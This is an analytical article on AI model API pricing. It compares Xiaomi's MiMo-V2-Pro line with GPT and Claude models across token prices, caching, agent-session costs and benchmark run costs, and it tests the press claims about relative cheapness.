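| Cache reads | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Input | 1.75 | 5.0 |
| Output | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Input price plus output price | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Three input tokens for each output token | 3.2 | 6.7 |

VentureBeat added the prices of a million input tokens and a million output tokens, which gives $4 for MiMo-V2-Pro, $15.75 for GPT-5.2 and $30 for Opus 4.6. This method suits customers who use as many output tokens as input tokens. Few do, and the method makes models with expensive output look worse than they would on most bills.

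A common alternative assumes three input tokens for each output token. For Opus 4.6, the average price per million tokens is then

(3 × $5 + $25) / 4 = $10

compared with $1.50 for MiMo-V2-Pro and $4.81 for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* uses this blend to sort proprietary models into price classes. LLM Stats' *Claude Opus 4.6 vs MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) probably uses it too, because it calls MiMo-V2-Pro "6.7x cheaper per token" than Opus 4.6.

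If two models use the same number of tokens of each type, the ratio between their bills lies between the lowest and highest price ratios for those types. GPT-5.2 would therefore cost at most 4.7 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro. The press claim that MiMo-V2-Pro costs a sixth or a seventh as much as its rivals could be true compared with Opus 4.6 at list prices, but compared with GPT-5.2 it could be true only if the two models used different numbers of tokens.

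### Where "one-fifth" comes from

On its second launch page, Xiaomi gives MiMo-V2-Pro's price as "only one-fifth of theirs", meaning Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The two Claude models have different prices, so MiMo-V2-Pro can't cost a fifth of both on the same type of token:

| | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiMo as a share of Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | MiMo as a share of Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
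| Input | $1.00 | $3.00 | 33% | $5.00 | **20%** |
| Output | $3.00 | $15.00 | **20%** | $25.00 | 12% |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.30 | 67% | $0.50 | 40% |

The claim is exact for Opus 4.6's input price and Sonnet 4.6's output price. It understates the saving on Opus 4.6's output and overstates the saving on Sonnet 4.6's input. It is fair as a rough average of the input and output prices, but it does not account for cache reads, where the saving is much smaller.

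Xiaomi made the claim only about Anthropic's models, and its price table leaves out OpenAI's, although its benchmark results include GPT-5.2. MiMo-V2-Pro's input price of $1 would have looked much less impressive next to GPT-5.2's $1.75.

### The bill for an agent session

Suppose an agent works on a task for 19 steps, and each step adds about 10,500 tokens to the history, such as the contents of a file or the model's previous answer. By the last step, the history is 200,000 tokens long. The agent sends the model the entire history so far at every step, so the model reads 2 million tokens in total, of which 200,000 are new and 1.8 million are repeats. Suppose the model also writes 50,000 tokens, including its reasoning.

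If the cache supplies all the repeats, the session costs:

| | MiMo-V2-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million cached input tokens | $0.36 | $0.32 | $0.90 |
| 200,000 new input tokens | $0.20 | $0.35 | $1.25 |
| 50,000 output tokens | $0.15 | $0.70 | $1.25 |
| **Total** | **$0.71** | **$1.37** | **$3.40** |

The Opus 4.6 total includes the cache-write fee and would be $3.15 without it. Opus 4.6 therefore costs 4.4 to 4.8 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro, so "one-fifth" is about right for this session. The same session would cost $2.04 with Sonnet 4.6, about three times the MiMo-V2-Pro total.

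GPT-5.2 costs only 1.9 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro for the session, mainly because there are 40 input tokens for every output token, and MiMo-V2-Pro's big price advantage is on output. Without caching, GPT-5.2 would still cost only about twice as much.

Xiaomi also discounts cached tokens by only 80%, compared with OpenAI's 90%, so MiMo-V2-Pro's cached tokens cost slightly more than GPT-5.2's, even though its uncached tokens cost much less. Cache reads make up half of the MiMo-V2-Pro bill. If Xiaomi's discount were 90%, the session would have cost $0.53 on MiMo-V2-Pro, and GPT-5.2 would have been 2.6 times as expensive.

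MiMo-V2-Pro's price advantage shrinks further if the agent takes many small steps. An agent that built up the same history in 101 steps would read 10 million cached tokens. If the new input and the output stayed the same, the bill would be $2.35 with MiMo-V2-Pro and $2.80 with GPT-5.2, a difference of less than 20%.

These calculations assume that all three models use the same number of tokens, but models can split even the same text into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 splits text differently from its predecessor, Opus 4.6. According to Finout, which sells tools for tracking cloud costs, this change raised customers' effective costs by up to 35%, although the list price stayed the same.

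### Above 256,000 tokens

Xiaomi doubled all its MiMo-V2-Pro prices for inputs longer than 256,000 tokens. Its price table suggests that the higher rate applied to the whole request, not just to the tokens above the limit. If so, a request with 250,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens cost about $0.27, and increasing the input by 20% to 300,000 tokens more than doubled the cost, to $0.63.

Anthropic had a similar surcharge when it released Opus 4.6 in February. It charged $10 for input and $37.50 for output on prompts above 200,000 tokens, according to the technology site Verdict. Anthropic dropped the surcharge before MiMo-V2-Pro came out on 18 March. It announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that the standard price would cover the full window of 1 million tokens. Willison (2026) dates the change to 13 March.

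Those five days made a big difference to the comparison. The 300,000-token request cost $1.63 with Opus 4.6, 2.6 times as much as with MiMo-V2-Pro. With the surcharge, it would have cost $3.19, or about five times as much as with MiMo-V2-Pro.

Willison notes that OpenAI still charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google still charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000. OpenAI lists only one set of prices for GPT-5.2, which has a 400,000-token context window.

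GPT-5.2 could be the cheaper model just above Xiaomi's 256,000-token limit. A single agent step with 260,000 cached input tokens, 10,000 new ones and 2,500 output tokens would cost about $0.14 with MiMo-V2-Pro and $0.10 with GPT-5.2. A developer using MiMo-V2-Pro therefore had good reason to shorten an agent's history before it reached the limit, in addition to the model's weaker results on very long inputs.

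### Cheaper rivals in March

MiMo-V2-Pro was cheap compared with American flagship models, but not compared with other Chinese models. The table uses VentureBeat's list of March prices and the blend of three input tokens to one output token:

| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Blended price | Intelligence Index 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.53 | 50 |
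| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | $0.60 | $3.00 | $1.20 | 47 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 | 49 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | $1.00 | $3.20 | $1.55 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | $1.75 | $14.00 | $4.81 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10.00 | 53 |

MiniMax M2.7 is the least favorable comparison for Xiaomi, because it scored about the same as MiMo-V2-Pro on the index and cost about a third as much. GLM-5 matched MiMo-V2-Pro in price and score. Kimi K2.5 was a fifth cheaper than MiMo-V2-Pro on this blend but scored two points lower.

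The large price gap was between Chinese and American models, and Xiaomi was one of several Chinese companies with low prices. Some American models were also cheap. Google charged $0.50 and $3 for Gemini 3 Flash, and xAI charged $0.20 and $0.50 for Grok 4.1 Fast, though neither was its developer's flagship.

On 22 May, Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) listed the smaller MiMo-V2-Flash at $0.10 for input and $0.30 for output, exactly a tenth of MiMo-V2-Pro's prices. Flash scored slightly higher than Pro on SWE-bench Verified but eight points lower on the Intelligence Index.

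### The May price cut

Xiaomi launched the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, on 22 April at the same $1 and $3, the news site ProPakistani (2026) reported. At the time, Xiaomi stopped charging double for long inputs in its subscription plans, but still charged customers who paid by the token the higher rate.

That changed on 27 May, when Xiaomi permanently cut the prices of the V2.5 models and removed the higher rate. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026), the company advertised reductions of up to 99%. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, lists the new dollar prices, from which the reductions for MiMo-V2.5-Pro follow:

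| | New price | Old price, up to 256,000 tokens | Reduction | Old price, above 256,000 tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.435 | $1.00 | 57% | $2.00 | 78% |
| Output | $0.87 | $3.00 | 71% | $6.00 | 86% |
| Cache read | $0.0036 | $0.20 | 98% | $0.40 | 99% |

The advertised 99% saving therefore applies only to cache reads in very long requests. New input in ordinary requests was 57% cheaper. But cache reads made up half of the agent session's bill, so the session's cost fell by about 80%, from $0.71 to $0.14.

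Xiaomi attributes the cut to more efficient caching. Much of the model uses sliding window attention, which relates each token only to recent ones, so those parts don't need the whole text cached. Xiaomi adapted its software to this, which reduced the cached data it moves between types of memory to almost a seventh and let it cache nearly five times as many tokens.

This would explain why cache reads fell the most, but not why the new input price exactly matched DeepSeek's. According to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026), DeepSeek had cut its V4-Pro price by 75% on 22 May, and Alibaba had offered one of its models at half price four days later. As recently as April, Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's AI team, had warned against blind price wars. Xiaomi could probably afford the cut because of better caching, and probably chose its size in response to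 competitors.

Xiaomi's announcement didn't include MiMo-V2-Pro. Customers who still requested that model began to benefit on 1 June, when Xiaomi started sending their requests to MiMo-V2.5-Pro and charging the new model's prices.

### Prices in late 2026

MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Xiaomi released in September, has the same prices as MiMo-V2.5-Pro after the cut. Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), as of 18 November, still lists cache writes as "limited-time free", eight months after the offer began. Customers who can wait for their results can submit requests in batches at half price. A faster version, UltraSpeed, costs ten times as much as the standard one. Its input price of $4.35 is higher than Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen reported Xiaomi's claim that UltraSpeed writes up to 20 times as fast.

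Anthropic's prices have fallen too, but by less. Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, 20% less than Opus 4.6 did. Its cache reads cost $0.20, 60% less than before, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 4.8*, which has been updated for the newer model.

OpenAI's best model has become more expensive. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cache reads. OpenAI also sells cheaper models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which is listed at $2 for input and $10 for output in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from before the GPT-6.2 release. Those prices are fairly close to GPT-5.2's, but OpenAI now also charges for cache writes, at 1.25 times the input price or more.

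At these prices, the same agent session would cost the following, leaving out cache-write fees:

| Model | Session cost | Multiple of Xiaomi's price at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2026** | | |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | $0.71 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.37 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.15 | 4.4 |
| **Late 2026** | | |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $0.14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.16 | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.32 | 32 |

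Xiaomi's price advantage on agent work is therefore much larger than it was in March, mainly because its cache reads now cost almost nothing. Claims about this advantage have also grown. In October, the Chinese technology site IT之家 wrote in *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026) that the V2.6 models cost between a twentieth and a sixtieth as much as foreign models of equal intelligence.

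Opus 5.5 costs 9 times as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro for input, 23 times as much for output and 56 times as much for cache reads, so the claim holds for two of the three prices. Opus 5.5 is also the stronger model, which accounts for part of the difference. Anthropic says it matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 scored seven points higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the September version of the index.

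## The cost of running the index

Artificial Analysis also calculates what a model's tokens cost over the whole set of tests. In March 2026, it reported $348 for MiMo-V2-Pro, $2,304 for GPT-5.2 (xhigh) and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6 (max). GPT-5.2 therefore cost 6.6 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost 7.1 times as much. These ratios are probably the source of the claim that MiMo-V2-Pro was six to seven times cheaper.

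VentureBeat's article opens by putting the model at "around a seventh or sixth the cost" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's if the customer sends fewer than 256,000 tokens, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. Only the costs of running the index match it for both rivals, at between six and just over seven times the cost of MiMo-V2-Pro. VentureBeat quotes those costs further down, immediately before it writes of "roughly 1/7th the cost". The figure could also be a comparison of token prices, since the 256,000-token condition comes from Xiaomi's price list. However, in VentureBeat's own price table, GPT-5.2 costs only 3.9 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro, and Opus 4.6 costs 7.5 times as much.

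### Splitting the bill

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, a page from the same period, explains the calculation. The company multiplies the tokens a model used by the model's input and output prices. If it repeated a test to get a more reliable score, it counts only one run. The $348 is therefore less than all the runs would have cost at list prices.

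Artificial Analysis published the number of output tokens for each model, including the counts for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in February. Multiplying each count by the model's output price gives the cost of output. The rest of the cost of running the index should be almost entirely input, apart from small rounding errors, so dividing it by the input price gives a rough number of input tokens.

| | MiMo-V2-Pro | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) |
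|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 77 million | 130 million | 58 million |
| Output price per million | $3 | $14 | $25 |
| Cost of output | $231 | $1,820 | $1,450 |
| Remainder | $117 | $484 | $1,036 |
| Input price per million | $1 | $1.75 | $5 |
| Implied input tokens | 117 million | 277 million | 207 million |
| **Total** | **$348** | **$2,304** | **$2,486** |

The 70 million reasoning tokens account for about $210 of MiMo-V2-Pro's bill, or 60%, and the answers for only about $21.

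A few tests account for most of the tokens. Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens on the office tasks of GDPval-AA. If that figure includes both input and output, it is 60% of the model's total, although GDPval-AA makes up only a sixth of the index score. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 47 million of its 74 million output tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, which has a weight of 12.5%. The cost of running the index therefore depends heavily on the length of the tests and the number of questions, and a different set of tests could produce quite different ratios.

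### High prices or many tokens

GPT-5.2 cost 6.6 times as much to run as MiMo-V2-Pro, partly because it used more tokens. If it had generated 77 million output tokens, as MiMo-V2-Pro did, instead of 130 million, it would have cost about $1,560, or 4.5 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro. With the same number of input tokens as well, it would have cost about $1,280, or 3.7 times as much. The ratio of 6.6 is therefore roughly a price difference of 3.7 times multiplied by a usage difference of 1.8 times.

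Opus 4.6 used a quarter fewer output tokens than MiMo-V2-Pro, but apparently about 90 million more input tokens. At Anthropic's prices, these differences almost cancel out. Running the index on Opus 4.6 cost $2,486, and it would have cost about $2,510 with MiMo-V2-Pro's token counts. Almost all of the cost gap between the two models therefore comes from price per token. Artificial Analysis also attributed Opus 4.6's high cost to its price rather than its token use.

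The extra input probably comes from the agent tests, where a model that takes more steps processes much more input. Opus 4.6 checks its finished files as images, which adds steps and input. Some of the saving with the text-only MiMo-V2-Pro may therefore come from less thorough checking.

Sonnet 4.6 cost 40% less per token than Opus 4.6, but running the index on it cost $2,088, only 16% less, because it used more tokens. It produced 28% more output, and the same calculation as above implies that it also processed over 50% more input.

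Artificial Analysis called MiMo-V2-Pro more token efficient than its peers, meaning other Chinese models. GLM-5 generated 109 million tokens and Kimi K2.5 generated 89 million. GLM-5 had almost the same prices as MiMo-V2-Pro but cost $547 to run. With MiMo-V2-Pro's token counts, it would have cost about $363.

MiMo-V2-Pro doesn't look efficient in a wider comparison. It used more output tokens than the median for reasoning models in a similar price range, which Dataconomy puts at 13 million. Many of those models are probably much weaker, so the median is a poor yardstick for a model that scored 49. But Opus 4.6 used fewer output tokens than MiMo-V2-Pro and scored higher. Models split text into tokens differently, so their token counts are not exactly comparable. Their costs are, because customers pay for tokens as the provider counts them.

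### What caching would change

In February, Artificial Analysis warned that its totals excluded discounts for cached input, and it did not include them in the index costs until June. The March comparison therefore applies the full input price each time an agent resends its history.

The missing discounts make all three totals too high, but they hardly affect the claim. Suppose the cache had supplied 80% of each model's input:

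| | Cost without caching | Multiple of MiMo-V2-Pro | Cost with 80% cached | Multiple of MiMo-V2-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro | $348 | 1 | $273 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | $2,304 | 6.6 | $1,956 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | $2,486 | 7.1 | $1,740 | 6.4 |

Anthropic's fee for writing to the cache would raise the Opus 4.6 total to about $1,790, or 6.6 times MiMo-V2-Pro's. With or without that fee, GPT-5.2 becomes the most expensive of the three, because output makes up more of its bill and caching doesn't make output cheaper. The "six to seven times" figure remains about right for these tests.

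The index's cost comparison does not hold for every kind of work. On the index, MiMo-V2-Pro used about 1.5 input tokens for each output token, compared with 40 in the agent session priced earlier, where GPT-5.2 cost 1.9 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro. A developer whose agent rereads long files and writes short changes can expect a smaller saving than the index suggests, especially compared with GPT-5.2. Someone whose questions need a lot of reasoning can expect a saving closer to the one on the index.

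### Cheaper settings

Both American models ran at their top reasoning settings, so a fairer test of Xiaomi's price advantage would compare the cost of running MiMo-V2-Pro with that of another developer's model that scores about 49.

Turning off reasoning greatly reduces output. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* (2026) lists a score of 46.5 with 11 million output tokens, which cost $275 at Anthropic's price. If the model read as much input as it did at the max setting, the total was about $1,300, or 3.8 times the cost of MiMo-V2-Pro. The input figure is a guess, but Opus 4.6 would have cost more even with far less input. To match Xiaomi's $348, it would have had to run the whole index on fewer than 15 million input tokens, and even MiMo-V2-Pro needed about 117 million.

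MiMo-V2-Pro therefore scored higher and cost less than Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned off. Opus 4.6's intermediate reasoning settings, including Anthropic's default, probably cost between $1,300 and $2,486. GPT-5.2 is also cheaper without reasoning, but its score of 34 is well below MiMo-V2-Pro's.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's previous flagship, is the closest match to MiMo-V2-Pro. In January, The Decoder reported that it scored 49 and cost $1,510 to run. That is the same score as MiMo-V2-Pro at 4.3 times the cost. The January costs seem comparable with the later ones, since GPT-5.2 cost $2,322 then and $2,304 afterwards. Opus 4.6 at max effort cost $976 more than Opus 4.5 and scored about four points higher.

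### The Pareto frontier

Artificial Analysis placed MiMo-V2-Pro on the Pareto frontier of its chart of score against cost, which means that no other model on the chart beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other.

The table gives the scores and costs that Artificial Analysis published for version 4.0 between January and March. The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

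| Model | Score | Cost to run the index | Multiple of MiMo-V2-Pro | On the frontier of this list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | $892 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 53 | $2,486 | 7.1 | No |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 51 | $2,304 | 6.6 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 51 | $2,088 | 6.0 | No |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $547 | 1.6 | Yes |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 49 | $348 | 1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | $1,510 | 4.3 | No |

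MiMo-V2-Pro is on the frontier because every model in the list with a higher score cost more. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are not on it because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored higher than either and cost less than half as much. Gemini generated 57 million output tokens, about as many as Opus 4.6, at less than half the price per token.

VentureBeat compared MiMo-V2-Pro with "Western incumbents", but the sevenfold saving it reported applies to two models that were poor value by the same measure. This weakens its claim more than any detail of the calculation does. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released a month before MiMo-V2-Pro, cost only 2.6 times as much and scored eight points higher. However, its GDPval-AA rating of 1316 was 110 points below MiMo-V2-Pro's, so Xiaomi's model was both better and cheaper for office work.

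Being on the frontier is also a weak distinction, because the cheapest model is always on it, however low its score, and so is the highest-scoring model, however expensive. A small difference in score can also decide whether a model is included. GLM-5 is on the frontier only because it scored one point more than MiMo-V2-Pro, a difference within the index's margin of error. If the two are equally capable, GLM-5 costs $199 more without performing better.

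MiMo-V2-Pro may have lost its place within a week to MiniMax M2.7, which scored 50 and had much lower prices. Running the index on M2.7 would have cost about $128 with MiMo-V2-Pro's token counts. M2.7 would have had to use 2.7 times as many tokens to cost as much as MiMo-V2-Pro.

### Cost per task

With version 4.1 of the index in June 2026, Artificial Analysis began to count cached input at its reduced price. It also introduced the cost per task, defined as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. More recent pages describe the figure as a weighted average, so the tests with the most questions no longer necessarily dominate it.

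The first results showed much larger cost gaps than those of March. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task, while GPT-5.5 (xhigh) cost $0.99, about 25 times as much as DeepSeek, and Claude Opus 4.8 (max) cost $1.78, about 45 times as much. The two American models did score higher than DeepSeek, by 11 and 12 points respectively.

Xiaomi's models show a similar change. Artificial Analysis lists no cost per task for MiMo-V2-Pro, so this comparison uses its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. On version 4.3, in September, Artificial Analysis put that model at $0.05 per task with a score of 26, and Sonnet 4.6 (max) at $2.49 with a score of 30. Sonnet 4.6 cost 6 times as much as Xiaomi's model in March and about 50 times as much in September.

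Anthropic hadn't raised its price. The main cause was Xiaomi's price cut in May, which made cached input almost free:

| Sonnet 4.6's price as a multiple of Xiaomi's | MiMo-V2-Pro, March | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 3 | 6.9 |
| Output | 5 | 17 |
| Cache reads | 1.5 | 83 |

The price cut reduced the cost of the earlier agent session to about a fifth. If it had the same effect on the index, MiMo-V2.5-Pro would have cost about $0.26 per task at the old prices, and Sonnet 4.6 would have cost about 10 times as much. Most of the ratio's increase from 6 to 50 therefore comes from the price cut.

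The new method of counting cached input also affects the cost gap, but the direction depends on the prices. In March, it would have narrowed the gap, because Xiaomi's price advantage was smallest on cache reads. After May, it widened the gap, because cache reads had become Xiaomi's largest advantage. The index had meanwhile moved toward long agent tasks, which repeat a lot of input.

Prices still don't explain the whole gap. If both models used the same number of tokens, the agent session would cost only about 15 times as much with Sonnet 4.6 as with MiMo-V2.5-Pro. To reach 50 times, Sonnet 4.6 probably used many more tokens, unless the index tasks reuse far more input than that session does. The June results support the idea that it used more tokens. Sonnet 4.6 (max) took 13.5 minutes per task, the longest of the leading models, and Artificial Analysis attributed its slowness compared with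 Opus 4.8 to the number of output tokens. Turning off its reasoning would make it cheaper but lower its score to 25 or less, just below MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

The cost gap with other Chinese models also grew. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives GLM-5.2 (max) a score of 34 and a cost of $0.96 per task, 19 times that of MiMo-V2.5-Pro. In March, GLM-5 had cost only 1.6 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6 35B A3B with a score of 18 and a cost of $0.48 per task, also more than MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The Alibaba model has only about 3 billion active parameters, compared with 42 billion for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so it should need far less computation per token. A low cost per task therefore doesn't prove that a model is cheap to operate, because it also reflects the prices the provider sets, above all for cached input.

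Xiaomi's figure is unusually sensitive to how much input comes from the cache, because new input costs about 120 times as much as cached input. If a tenth of the repeated input in the agent session missed the cache, the bill would rise by more than half with MiMo-V2.5-Pro but by only about 30% with Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis now bases its costs on ongoing measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate rather than the rate during the test, so a model's cost per task can change even when its prices and the tests stay the same.
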